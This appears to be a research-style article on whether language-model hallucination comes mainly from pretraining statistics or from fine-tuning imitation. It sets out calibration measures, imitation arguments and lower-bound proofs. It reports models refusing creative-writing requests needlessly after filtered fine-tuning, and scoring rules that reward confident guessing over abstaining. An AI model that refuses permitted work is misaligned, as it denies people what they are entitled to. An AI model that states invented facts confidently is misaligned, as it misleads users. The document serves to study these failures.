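# Pretraining statistics versus fine-tuning imitation as the main source of language model hallucination

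## Training stages, hallucination and calibration

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. Some of what it writes is false, and researchers call a plausible falsehood stated as fact a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

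The model had clearly learned the format of a birthday, but researchers disagree about which part of its training led it to make one up.

### One question through four stages

Developers train a model in stages, each with a different objective. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of Edda Morrow, an invented botanist, and the date, 9 October, appears only in one online obituary.

Pretraining fits the model to a very large corpus of text. The model gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the cross-entropy loss

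$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log \hat{p}(x)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the corpus comes. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to text that does occur. Nothing in the formula marks a sentence as true or false: as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post on the paper, points out, the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. What comes out is the base model. It has met a great many sentences in which a name and the words "was born on" precede a date, so after Morrow's name and those words it puts nearly all its probability on dates. It may have retained 9 October from its one exposure to the obituary. If it has not, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, a date drawn from that spread is wrong 364 times in 365. The base model can also give some probability to "I don't know", in so far as people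 in the corpus reply to such questions that way.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a target answer written by a person or another model. The loss is still next-token prediction, now applied to the target answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use this standard loss in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The base model might have followed a question about Morrow with a second question or a paragraph of biography, but after SFT it answers in the style of the targets. Targets that give exact dates for obscure people also make the model more likely to give a date for Morrow, while targets that read "I don't know" make it more likely to abstain. SFT can also make a model forget facts it had learned, so a model that had 9 October right can lose that date while learning other facts.

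Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons in which people, or a model standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. For the Morrow question, the preferred answer depends on what the raters check. A rater who finds the obituary will mark "I don't know" above "14 March", but one in a hurry may well prefer the exact date because it looks more helpful.

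Reinforcement learning can work without raters. The model produces several answers, a program scores each, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers to maximize the expected reward. The scoring rule then determines whether training favors guessing an unknown birthday or abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes training on a set of school mathematics problems in which any response without a matching number earns zero. Under that rule, answering a birthday question with "I don't know" would always earn 0, while a random date would earn 1/365 on average. If the rule also deducted a point for each wrong date, a random date would earn about −0.99 on average, so abstaining would score higher.

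Post-training is all training after pretraining. In practice, developers mix and repeat its stages, which is one reason it is hard to attribute an error in a finished product to any one of them.

### What studies count as a hallucination

The word covers at least four measures in the research literature, and they can move in opposite directions.

The broadest definition of hallucination is any wrong answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) counts every answer that differs from the dataset's reference answer. By this definition, "14 March" is a hallucination regardless of what the model had previously learned or how low a probability it gave that date.

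Kaplan and colleagues use a much narrower measure, counting only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. By this measure, "14 March" counts only if the model used to answer "9 October". This suits their study of factual forgetting, but an experiment that uses the measure cannot trace an error to a gap left by pretraining, because it excludes questions with such gaps. Conversely, a study that counts all wrong answers in a base model cannot trace an error to SFT, because the model has not yet undergone it.

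A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Simhi and colleagues divide errors this way, using a threshold on a certainty score. With a threshold of 0.5, the wrong answer "14 March" is a confident error if the model gave it a probability of 0.7, and an ordinary error if it gave it 0.01. Many writers use "confident" more loosely. OpenAI defines hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", without setting a threshold.

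Another kind of hallucination is a statement that a supplied text does not support. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source, whether or not the output is factually correct. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful. Faithfulness matters for summaries and translations. It matters less in the Morrow example, because the model was not given a text about her.

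Some researchers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, treat hallucination and low factual accuracy as separate problems. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across benchmarks therefore partly means comparing definitions of hallucination.

A made-up example shows how far apart the measures can drift. A developer asks a model the same 100 questions before and after a round of SFT, without supplying any text:

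| | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 35 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong answers to questions the model got right before SFT | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong answers with answer confidence above 0.8 | 15 | 20 |

After SFT, the model gives half as many wrong answers, almost entirely because it abstains more. But it now gets eight facts wrong that it previously got right, and it makes a third more confident errors. The table could therefore be used to argue either that SFT reduces hallucination or that it increases it.

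Abstention has the same kind of effect in real tests. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference descriptions on 38.80% of questions, but Llama had a lower hallucination rate (30.00% versus 58.67%) because it declined to answer more often.

Which model appears to hallucinate more can also depend on the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 6,000 hard factual questions and defined the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while Grok 4 had 39% and 64%. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly and Grok 4 about 39%, which makes Haiku look much safer. But when abstentions and partly correct answers are excluded, about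 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with about 50% of Grok 4's.

Newer models recall far more, but the most accurate ones still don't necessarily hallucinate the least. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy on this benchmark, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. By 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led on accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

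### Three kinds of calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers apply calibration to language models in several ways, and the argument about pretraining depends on distinguishing them.

Generative calibration concerns the text that a model produces. A model has it at a given probability threshold if the texts to which it assigns a higher probability make up the same share of its own output as of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues write the gap between the two shares as δ and use it in their proof. The comparison involves no questions or right answers. Kalai and colleagues note that the test is easy to pass, since a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would pass it. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy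 incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call generative calibration a weak form of calibration.

Calibration of answer confidence does involve right answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual definition: among the predictions that a model makes with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the confidence is the product of the token probabilities,

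$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and researchers often take its $T$-th root, because long answers otherwise look improbable merely for being long. Good calibration in this sense is compatible with almost constant error. Take a thousand people as obscure as Morrow and a model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Whatever date it offers, its confidence is about 0.3%, and over many such people it is right about 0.3% of the time. It is calibrated, and nearly everything it tells the user is false.

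Stated confidence is the figure a model writes in its output, such as "I'm 80% sure". The model can write this beside an answer to which it gave a probability of 0.3. A model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its stated percentages, or the other way round, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask that every evaluation state which it tests. They also list hedging and refusal as signals of confidence. Users see these signals and the stated percentages, not the token probabilities.

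OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports two tests of calibration on the same set of short factual questions. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, models consistently overstated it. The second test put each question to a model 100 times and used the frequency of each answer to estimate the model's confidence in it. For o1-preview, that frequency roughly equaled the model's accuracy.

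According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated, and the result can depend on how calibration is measured, even for identical answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

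### Expected calibration error

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

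Suppose that a model gives 100 answers, which fall into three bins:

| Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.00 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. The model is overconfident at high confidence and slightly underconfident at low confidence, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of these errors because it uses their absolute values.

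The ECE also depends on the bins. If all 100 answers go into one bin, average confidence is 0.69 and accuracy is 0.61, so the ECE drops to 0.08 with no change in the model, because some of the overconfidence and underconfidence cancels out. A worse problem is that a model can have an ECE of zero without telling good answers from bad. This model would have one if it gave every answer a confidence of 61%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this weakness for stated confidence. A low ECE is therefore not evidence of a low hallucination rate.

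### The two claims

Kaplan and colleagues cite John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the behavior-cloning claim that SFT teaches a model to copy a demonstrator's habit of answering without giving it the demonstrator's knowledge. On this view, the model offers a date for Morrow because its fine-tuning examples rewarded an answer every time, whether or not the base model knew the date.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination originates in pretraining statistics. A base model with good generative calibration, they claim, must produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern and seldom recur, even if every sentence in its corpus is true. On this view, the base model is already likely to output false birthdays before SFT begins, and the question is why post-training fails to remove them.

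## The argument that imitating better-informed writers teaches a model to invent answers

The AI researcher Leo Gao made the behavior-cloning claim in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. His short post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* discusses what happens when developers train a model to reproduce the recorded behavior of people who had more information than the model.

### Averaging over what the writer knew

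Gao's argument rests on a piece of elementary probability. Let $x$ be the text that a demonstrator writes in answer to a given question, and let $h$ be whatever the demonstrator knew and the model does not. Then

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

In the Morrow example, $h$ is her true birthday. The model can't see $h$, so it has to use one distribution $\hat{p}(x)$ for every value that $h$ might have. Its expected cross-entropy loss is

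$$-\sum_h P(h)\sum_x P(x \mid h)\log \hat{p}(x) = -\sum_x P(x)\log \hat{p}(x),$$

which is lowest when $\hat{p}(x) = P(x)$. A model that fits the demonstrations perfectly therefore reproduces the average over everything the demonstrator might have known. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the same result for imitation learning in general and call it policy averaging.

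The sum also shows that drawing a value of $h$ from $P(h)$, and then a text from $P(x \mid h)$, produces texts with exactly the distribution $P(x)$. So a model that samples from $P(x)$ behaves as if it had guessed the missing fact and then written what someone who had observed it would write. The model need not carry out these two steps internally, since the equivalence concerns only its output.

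Suppose that what the model has learned about Morrow leaves three possible birthdays, and that the targets for questions like this come from people who looked the date up and stated it flatly:

| True birthday ($h$) | $P(h)$ | What an informed writer puts | Probability that the model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 0.5 | "9 October" | 0.5 |
| 14 March | 0.3 | "14 March" | 0.3 |
| 2 June | 0.2 | "2 June" | 0.2 |

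Informed writers never answer "I don't know", so the average gives that answer a probability of zero. The model therefore never abstains, even though no date has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are accurate over many such people, a sampled answer is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. Always choosing the most likely date would raise that to 50%, and the answers would sound just as confident.

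Now suppose that the demonstrators fail to find the date one time in twenty, and then write "I don't know". The model will write "I don't know" 5% of the time because that is how often the demonstrators didn't know, and it would do so at the same rate if it were choosing among 365 dates instead of three. The harm comes from the gap between what the demonstrators know and what the model knows. Where the demonstrators are about as ignorant as the model, copying their rate of abstention is roughly right.

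The model in the table is "miscalibrated", to use the word in Gao's title, only in how it phrases its answers. Its confidence in them is accurate, but it states them flatly when its information supports at most a hedge. Gao complains that this kind of imitation "fails silently".

The problem gets worse as the model continues the text. Suppose it has sampled "14 March" and goes on to give Morrow's star sign. Every informed writer who put "14 March" would follow it with "Pisces", so the model now gives "Pisces" a probability close to 1, although the chance that Morrow was a Pisces is still 0.3. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model of the expert that can't see where the prize is picks each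 box half the time, which is reasonable. But after picking box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty, because in its data whoever opened box 1 found a prize there. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, a choice that carries no information about the boxes, which brings the probability back to one half. This requires a causal model of what the expert knew when choosing, which recorded demonstrations don't normally supply.

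An example from Weihs and colleagues is closer to abstention. An agent faces four doors. Door 1 gives a reward of 1 and opens with a fixed code, which the agent can find only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes at random. An expert who knows which door is good always opens it. The imitator, which doesn't know, picks evenly among those three doors and averages −2/3, although door 1 would give it 1. It never learns to use door 1 because the expert never needed it. Door 1 corresponds to answering "I don't know," which a language model would not learn from demonstrators who always had the answer.

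Gao's argument also applies to differences in skill. A person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, so a model that imitates that person will seldom use one either, even if its own arithmetic is bad. If the model instead knows more than the demonstrator, it will collect information it doesn't need and then act as though it knew only what the demonstrator knew. Gao thought this was generally less dangerous, though it could mislead developers about what a model can do.

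### Schulman's store of facts

Gao was writing about imitation in general. John Schulman used the idea to explain why chatbots invent answers in a public lecture on 19 April 2023, recorded in UC Berkeley's *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

According to The Decoder's report of the lecture, Schulman described a pretrained network as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from its training data. Fine-tuning then teaches the network a function that operates on this graph and outputs tokens. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the target answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains that fact, the network learns the behavior of outputting a fact it has, rather than anything new about films.

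Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the target "Solo". If the graph doesn't contain this fact, the function can't look it up, but training still pushes the network to produce a title, which teaches it to make up answers even though the target is correct.

Schulman also described the opposite problem, in which unsuitable targets train a network to withhold information it has stored. The Decoder's account attributes this to training on incorrect answers. The clearest case is a target that reads "I don't know" for a fact the network has stored, since the network can reproduce that target only by ignoring the fact. The people who write the targets can't avoid either mistake by being careful, because they don't know which facts the network has stored. Adding examples of admitted uncertainty shows the network how to express doubt but not when to express it,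 and Schulman looked to reinforcement learning to teach that.

Developers had begun to fine-tune small open models on the output of stronger ones, as was done to create Alpaca. Schulman expected this to make the small models hallucinate more often, because they have smaller graphs and more of ChatGPT's answers would contain facts they lack.

The evidence for the prediction is suggestive but doesn't quite establish the mechanism. Gudibande and Wallace (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The models imitated ChatGPT's style well enough that human raters could miss that they were less factual. On tasks that the imitation data did not cover heavily, they closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT. This is what one would expect if Schulman is right,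 but the models' failure to become more accurate doesn't show that imitation made them less accurate.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) does find that small models trained on a larger model's output got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly, by majority vote, before the training. One recurring failure was overconfidence passed down from the larger model, most often on questions of factual knowledge. But the paper traces that overconfidence to the larger model's own reinforcement learning, so the small models were copying a fault their teacher already had. Schulman makes the stronger claim that training on the output of a teacher that was always right would do the same harm.

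### Memorizing the pair or learning the habit

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg made the argument at greater length the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023). Goldberg limited it to requests for facts from the model's own memory, excluding creative writing and tasks that come with a text to work from. If the model has stored the target answer, SFT strengthens the link between the question and that answer, as developers want. If it hasn't, Goldberg saw two possible effects. The model may memorize that one question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful, since nobody can write a target for every question users will ask. Or the training may generalize, as SFT is meant to, and teach the model to make things up.

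Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds". That seems too strong. Policy averaging is provable, given a perfect fit to the demonstrations. Whether a neural network generalizes from a target it didn't know, and what it generalizes, are empirical questions, and the account as a whole needs four things to be true:

1. Some fine-tuning targets contain facts that the base model does not know.
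2. Training on such targets changes how the model answers other questions, and doesn't merely store the facts.
3. The change is a tendency to answer whether or not the model knows.
4. The base model did not have this tendency already.

### Do the targets go beyond what the model knows?

Human-written fine-tuning answers do contain claims the base model doesn't know, though most are familiar to it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and used a stronger model to split each answer into separate claims. For each claim that required factual knowledge, the stronger model wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen3-4B, answered each one twice. The researchers counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew an answer that implied it and no more than two drew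 an answer that contradicted it. The base model knew 79.4% of these claims.

One unknown claim in five is enough to affect most long answers. If unknown claims were spread at random, about 90% of answers with ten factual claims would contain at least one. The real share is lower, because unknown claims surely cluster in answers on obscure subjects. Qwen3-4B is also small, and the share should fall with larger base models, which know more of what a volunteer is likely to write. "Unknown" covers both facts that the model never learned and facts that it stored but can't reliably recall. Becker and colleagues cite concurrent work that finds recall to be the more common problem. Schulman's picture of a graph that either has a fact or lacks it doesn't account for facts that are stored but hard to recall.

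### Does a true target teach more than its own fact?

Several readers objected to this step in comments under Goldberg's post. One asked why a model would learn to lie from targets that are true. Another thought Schulman was discussing fine-tuning that adjusts only the last few layers of a network. That reader argued that if developers update every parameter, SFT is essentially more pretraining and adds the missing fact to the model's stored knowledge, so the model will answer correctly the next time someone asks about the Han Solo film.

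Splitting the loss in two shows what these objections get right. Suppose that before training the model gives some title in reply to the Han Solo question with probability 0.6 and otherwise abstains, and that when it gives a title, it gives "Solo" with probability 0.05. Its loss on the target is

$$-\ln P(\text{title}) - \ln P(\text{Solo} \mid \text{title}) = -\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.05 \approx 0.51 + 3.00.$$

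Training can reduce the larger term, which stores a fact about one film, and to that extent the readers are right. It can also reduce the smaller term, which makes the model more likely to give a title. This second effect is more likely to carry over to other questions, because every target that gives an answer pushes in the same direction. It doesn't depend on the title being true, since a false title would have raised $P(\text{title})$ just as much, and storing the fact doesn't prevent it. A single update to the network's parameters can both memorize and generalize, although Goldberg presented these as alternatives.

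Targets that the model already knows also make it more ready to answer, but they are consistent with the good rule "answer if you have the fact" as well as the bad rule "always answer". Only targets it doesn't know conflict with the good rule.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a wide consensus that SFT mainly unlocks abilities the model already has. Becker and colleagues add that a model needs extensive evidence to learn a new fact reliably, and that SFT datasets are comparatively small.

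Updating every parameter doesn't seem to prevent hallucination either. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Expert evaluators examined 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fully fine-tuned models and judged that 87% came from the fine-tuning data. The problem was much rarer with LoRA. These human judgments are weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the data and checks whether the hallucinations persist. They also point to a slightly different fault from the one Schulman described. The fully fine-tuned models did store material from their targets, but then used it in answers where it didn't belong.

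### Is the lesson "answer anyway"?

A model trained on answers it doesn't know could learn something other than to invent answers. It might learn to give shorter answers or imitate a particular writer, or it might learn nothing that matters. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that SFT has typically demanded a complete answer to every prompt and left no way to express uncertainty, which is a reason to expect the model to learn to invent answers.

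Becker and colleagues tested this directly by varying the proportion of known claims in the targets. Every version of the training set had the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| Known share of factual claims in the targets | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
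|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models saw 302 refusals in training, but the refusal column shows that the two whose other targets contained unknown facts almost stopped refusing. This is hard to explain unless those two learned something close to "answer anyway". The experiment is limited because it used one base model and one dataset, and because the targets with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter.

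Two other results in the table count against a strong version of the account. Raising the unknown share of the targets from half to all made hardly any difference, so the harm isn't proportional to that share. And when the targets contained only factual claims known to the base model, 48% of the claims in the fine-tuned model's biographies were still unsupported, so unknown targets can't have caused those errors.

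The top row also undercuts Schulman and Goldberg's conclusion about method. Goldberg held that developers must use reinforcement learning because they can't know what a model knows and so can't write suitable targets. Becker and colleagues found out by querying the model, which took some compute, and plain SFT then taught it to refuse far more often on questions it would have got wrong. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that models default to "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions if that is the target for unfamiliar training examples. Models therefore learn to answer anyway because of the targets in the usual fine-tuning data, rather than because of imitation as such.

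Models can also learn to refuse requests unnecessarily. Becker and colleagues trained a model on target responses with unknown claims removed. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which didn't require factual knowledge.

### Was the base model innocent?

Gao's argument implies that pretraining teaches a model to make things up, though the reader who compared full fine-tuning to pretraining took for granted that it doesn't. Gao described prompting GPT-3, a base model, as behavior cloning on a larger scale, with the whole training corpus as the demonstrations, and said the problem "definitely happens in GPT-2/3 currently". Neither model had been through SFT on better-informed answers.

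The derivation supports him, since it doesn't depend on fine-tuning. It assumes only that the writer knew $h$ and the model doesn't. The person who wrote Edda Morrow's obituary knew her birthday or had a relative to ask, and obituary writers don't write that they don't know the date. A base model continuing the words "Edda Morrow was born on" imitates such writers, so it will average over dates exactly as in the first table. *Shaking the foundations* extends the argument to language models in the same way, where $h$ is anything that the writers of web text had access to and the model lacks, including their intentions and emotional state.

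The fourth premise therefore fails, at least in its simple form, but a weaker one may survive. Web text has many authors, and some of them admit ignorance by asking questions on forums or replying that they have no idea. Fine-tuning replaces them with a much smaller group of demonstrators who nearly always answer. Suppose that 30% of replies in the corpus to questions like the one about Morrow admit ignorance, against 2% of fine-tuning targets. A model that copied each group perfectly, and was right in 38% of the answers it gave, would produce about 43 wrong answers per 100 questions before fine-tuning and 61 after, an increase of 18. If the targets admitted ignorance 40% of the time, fine-tuning would instead reduce the number of wrong answers to 37. Another reader under Goldberg's post pointed to a real case of improvement in OpenAI's paper on its early assistant InstructGPT, where the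 models hallucinated less after SFT than before it.

Gao's argument predicts that a model will invent answers wherever it imitates better-informed people. Whether SFT makes this worse depends on how much its demonstrators know compared with the people who wrote the pretraining corpus. The two stages also differ in how often they repeat facts. The pretraining corpus contains Morrow's birthday only once, but it may repeat a famous birthday thousands of times, until the model can recall it as well as the writers could, without guessing. A fine-tuning set presents most of its facts only once or a few times.

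## The proof that a calibrated pretrained model makes errors on rare facts

Researchers can estimate how much a corpus leaves out from how often the facts in it repeat. Alan Turing devised this method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The argument that pretraining is the main source of hallucination depends on it.

### What a sample has missed

Suppose that ten documents each state one person's birthday. Four give Albert Einstein's, two Marie Curie's, two Charles Darwin's, one Edda Morrow's and one Jonas Pell's. Pell is a surveyor who, like Morrow, is obscure and fictional. How likely is an eleventh document from the same source to give the birthday of someone the first ten don't mention?

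The Good–Turing estimate is the share of the sample that consists of items seen exactly once, which here is 2/10, or 20%. We can see why by removing each document in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. Removing an Einstein document leaves three others about him. Only the Morrow and Pell documents are about someone the other nine don't mention. That is two cases in ten, so the eleventh document should be about someone new about 20% of the time.

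The missing mass is the probability that the next item is new. If the source mentions person $i$ with probability $q_i$, the expected missing mass after $N$ documents is $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^N$. The expected Good–Turing estimate is $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$, which is larger by at most $1/N$.

Ten documents are far too few for a reliable estimate. For $N$ documents, the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof puts the estimate within $1/N + 2.42\sqrt{\ln(4/\gamma)/N}$ of the missing mass, with probability at least $1-\gamma$. For a million documents and $\gamma = 0.01$, the margin is about 0.006. For ten documents it is greater than 1, so the guarantee gives no information about the missing mass.

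### From missing facts to false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024, first released in 2023), Kalai and Vempala used the estimate to derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate. Suppose 20% of what a source publishes consists of facts absent from the corpus. If a model's output resembles the source, about 20% of it must also be statements absent from the corpus. Nothing in the corpus distinguishes the true ones from the vastly more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

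The theorem relies on several simplifying assumptions. Documents are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the model produces documents without a prompt. Each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary piece of information that may be true or false, and every factoid in the training data is true. False factoids greatly outnumber true ones overall. Given the training data, factoids outside it are all equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

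Most of these assumptions deliberately make the model's task easier, because if errors occur even with perfect data, bad data can't be the whole explanation. The last one makes the task harder by ruling out patterns. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples of a factoid is a post about what someone had for lunch, where and why. If many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and would hallucinate less.

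Under these assumptions, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents $n$. $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false factoids. Kalai and Vempala compute the miscalibration by grouping factoids that have similar probabilities under the model, spreading the source's probability for each group evenly over its members, and measuring how far the result is from the model's distribution.

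The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, so any false statement the model generates must be absent from that data. The hallucination rate is then the share of output that is unseen, minus the share that is unseen but true. Calibration keeps the first share close to the missing mass. The second share is tiny because few unseen statements are true and the model can't distinguish them from false ones.

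The minimum hallucination rate depends on the type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches occur exactly once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it writes. Publishers, authors and indexes repeat the titles of books and articles, so few titles should occur only once, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest that limited model capacity may cause invented references instead. The theorem does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

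The lower bound is also surprisingly weak for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term $300|F|/|H|$ is about 0.82, and the bound is positive only if more than 82% of the documents state a birthday that occurs only once. The factor of 300 comes from requiring the bound to hold with 99% probability. For a bound that holds with 50% probability, the term shrinks to 6/364, or about 0.016.

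### Valid or invalid?

Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove a much better result for birthdays, and their proof allows for prompts and abstentions. They compare answering a question with the easier task of deciding whether a given answer is valid.

| Symbol | Meaning | For birthday questions |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | a prompt, which comes up with probability $\mu(c)$ | "When was Edda Morrow born?" |
| $r$ | a response to the prompt | "14 March" |
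| $\mathcal{V}_c$ | the set of valid responses to $c$ | the right date and "I don't know" |
| $\mathcal{E}_c$ | the set of plausible wrong responses to $c$ | the 364 wrong dates |
| $p(r \mid c)$ | the probability of $r$ in the training distribution | 0 for every wrong date |
| $\hat{p}(r \mid c)$ | the probability that the base model gives $r$ | 1/365 for each date, if it has no idea |
| err | the probability that the model gives a wrong response to a random prompt | how often it states a wrong date |

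The paper calls the easier task Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees a prompt and a response and must label the pair valid or invalid. Each pair has a 50% chance of coming from the training distribution, which contains only valid pairs. Otherwise, it combines a randomly drawn prompt with one of that prompt's wrong responses, each equally likely.

A language model can serve as the classifier without further training, because it already gives every response a probability. Let $K = \min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$ be the smallest number of wrong responses that any prompt has. The classifier labels $r$ valid if $\hat{p}(r \mid c) > 1/K$, and invalid otherwise. For birthdays the cutoff is 1/364, just above the 1/365 that each date gets from a model with no idea. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the probability that this classifier gives the wrong label, then

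$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c|\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta.$$

The fraction is small whenever a question has many possible wrong answers. For birthdays it is 2/364, or about 0.005. The last term, $\delta$, measures generative calibration at the cutoff. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of prompt–response pairs above it. Then

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|,$$

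where $\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})$ is the share of the model's own responses that fall in $\mathcal{A}$ and $p(\mathcal{A})$ is the share of training responses that do.

The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately, starting with accepting a wrong response. The examiner presents any given wrong response to $c$ with probability $\mu(c)/2|\mathcal{E}_c|$, which is at most $\mu(c)/2K$. The classifier accepts that response only if the model gives it a probability above $1/K$, so the model produces any wrong response the classifier accepts with probability above $\mu(c)/K$. The probability that the model produces a wrong response above the cutoff is therefore at least twice the probability that the classifier accepts a wrong response.

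The classifier may also reject a valid response. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of pairs at or below the cutoff. Half of the examiner's pairs come from the training distribution, so these mistakes have total probability $p(\mathcal{B})/2$, which doubles to $p(\mathcal{B})$. The model's own responses fall in $\mathcal{B}$ with probability at least $p(\mathcal{B}) - \delta$. Few of them can be valid, because a prompt has at most $\max_c|\mathcal{V}_c|$ valid responses and the model gives each one in $\mathcal{B}$ a probability of at most $1/K$, so the rest are wrong. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

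Three imaginary models show how the terms behave. Each answers questions about people whose birthdays it has never seen, and the training distribution always answers such questions with the right date:

| What the model does | $2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over all 365 dates | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
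| Always answers "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
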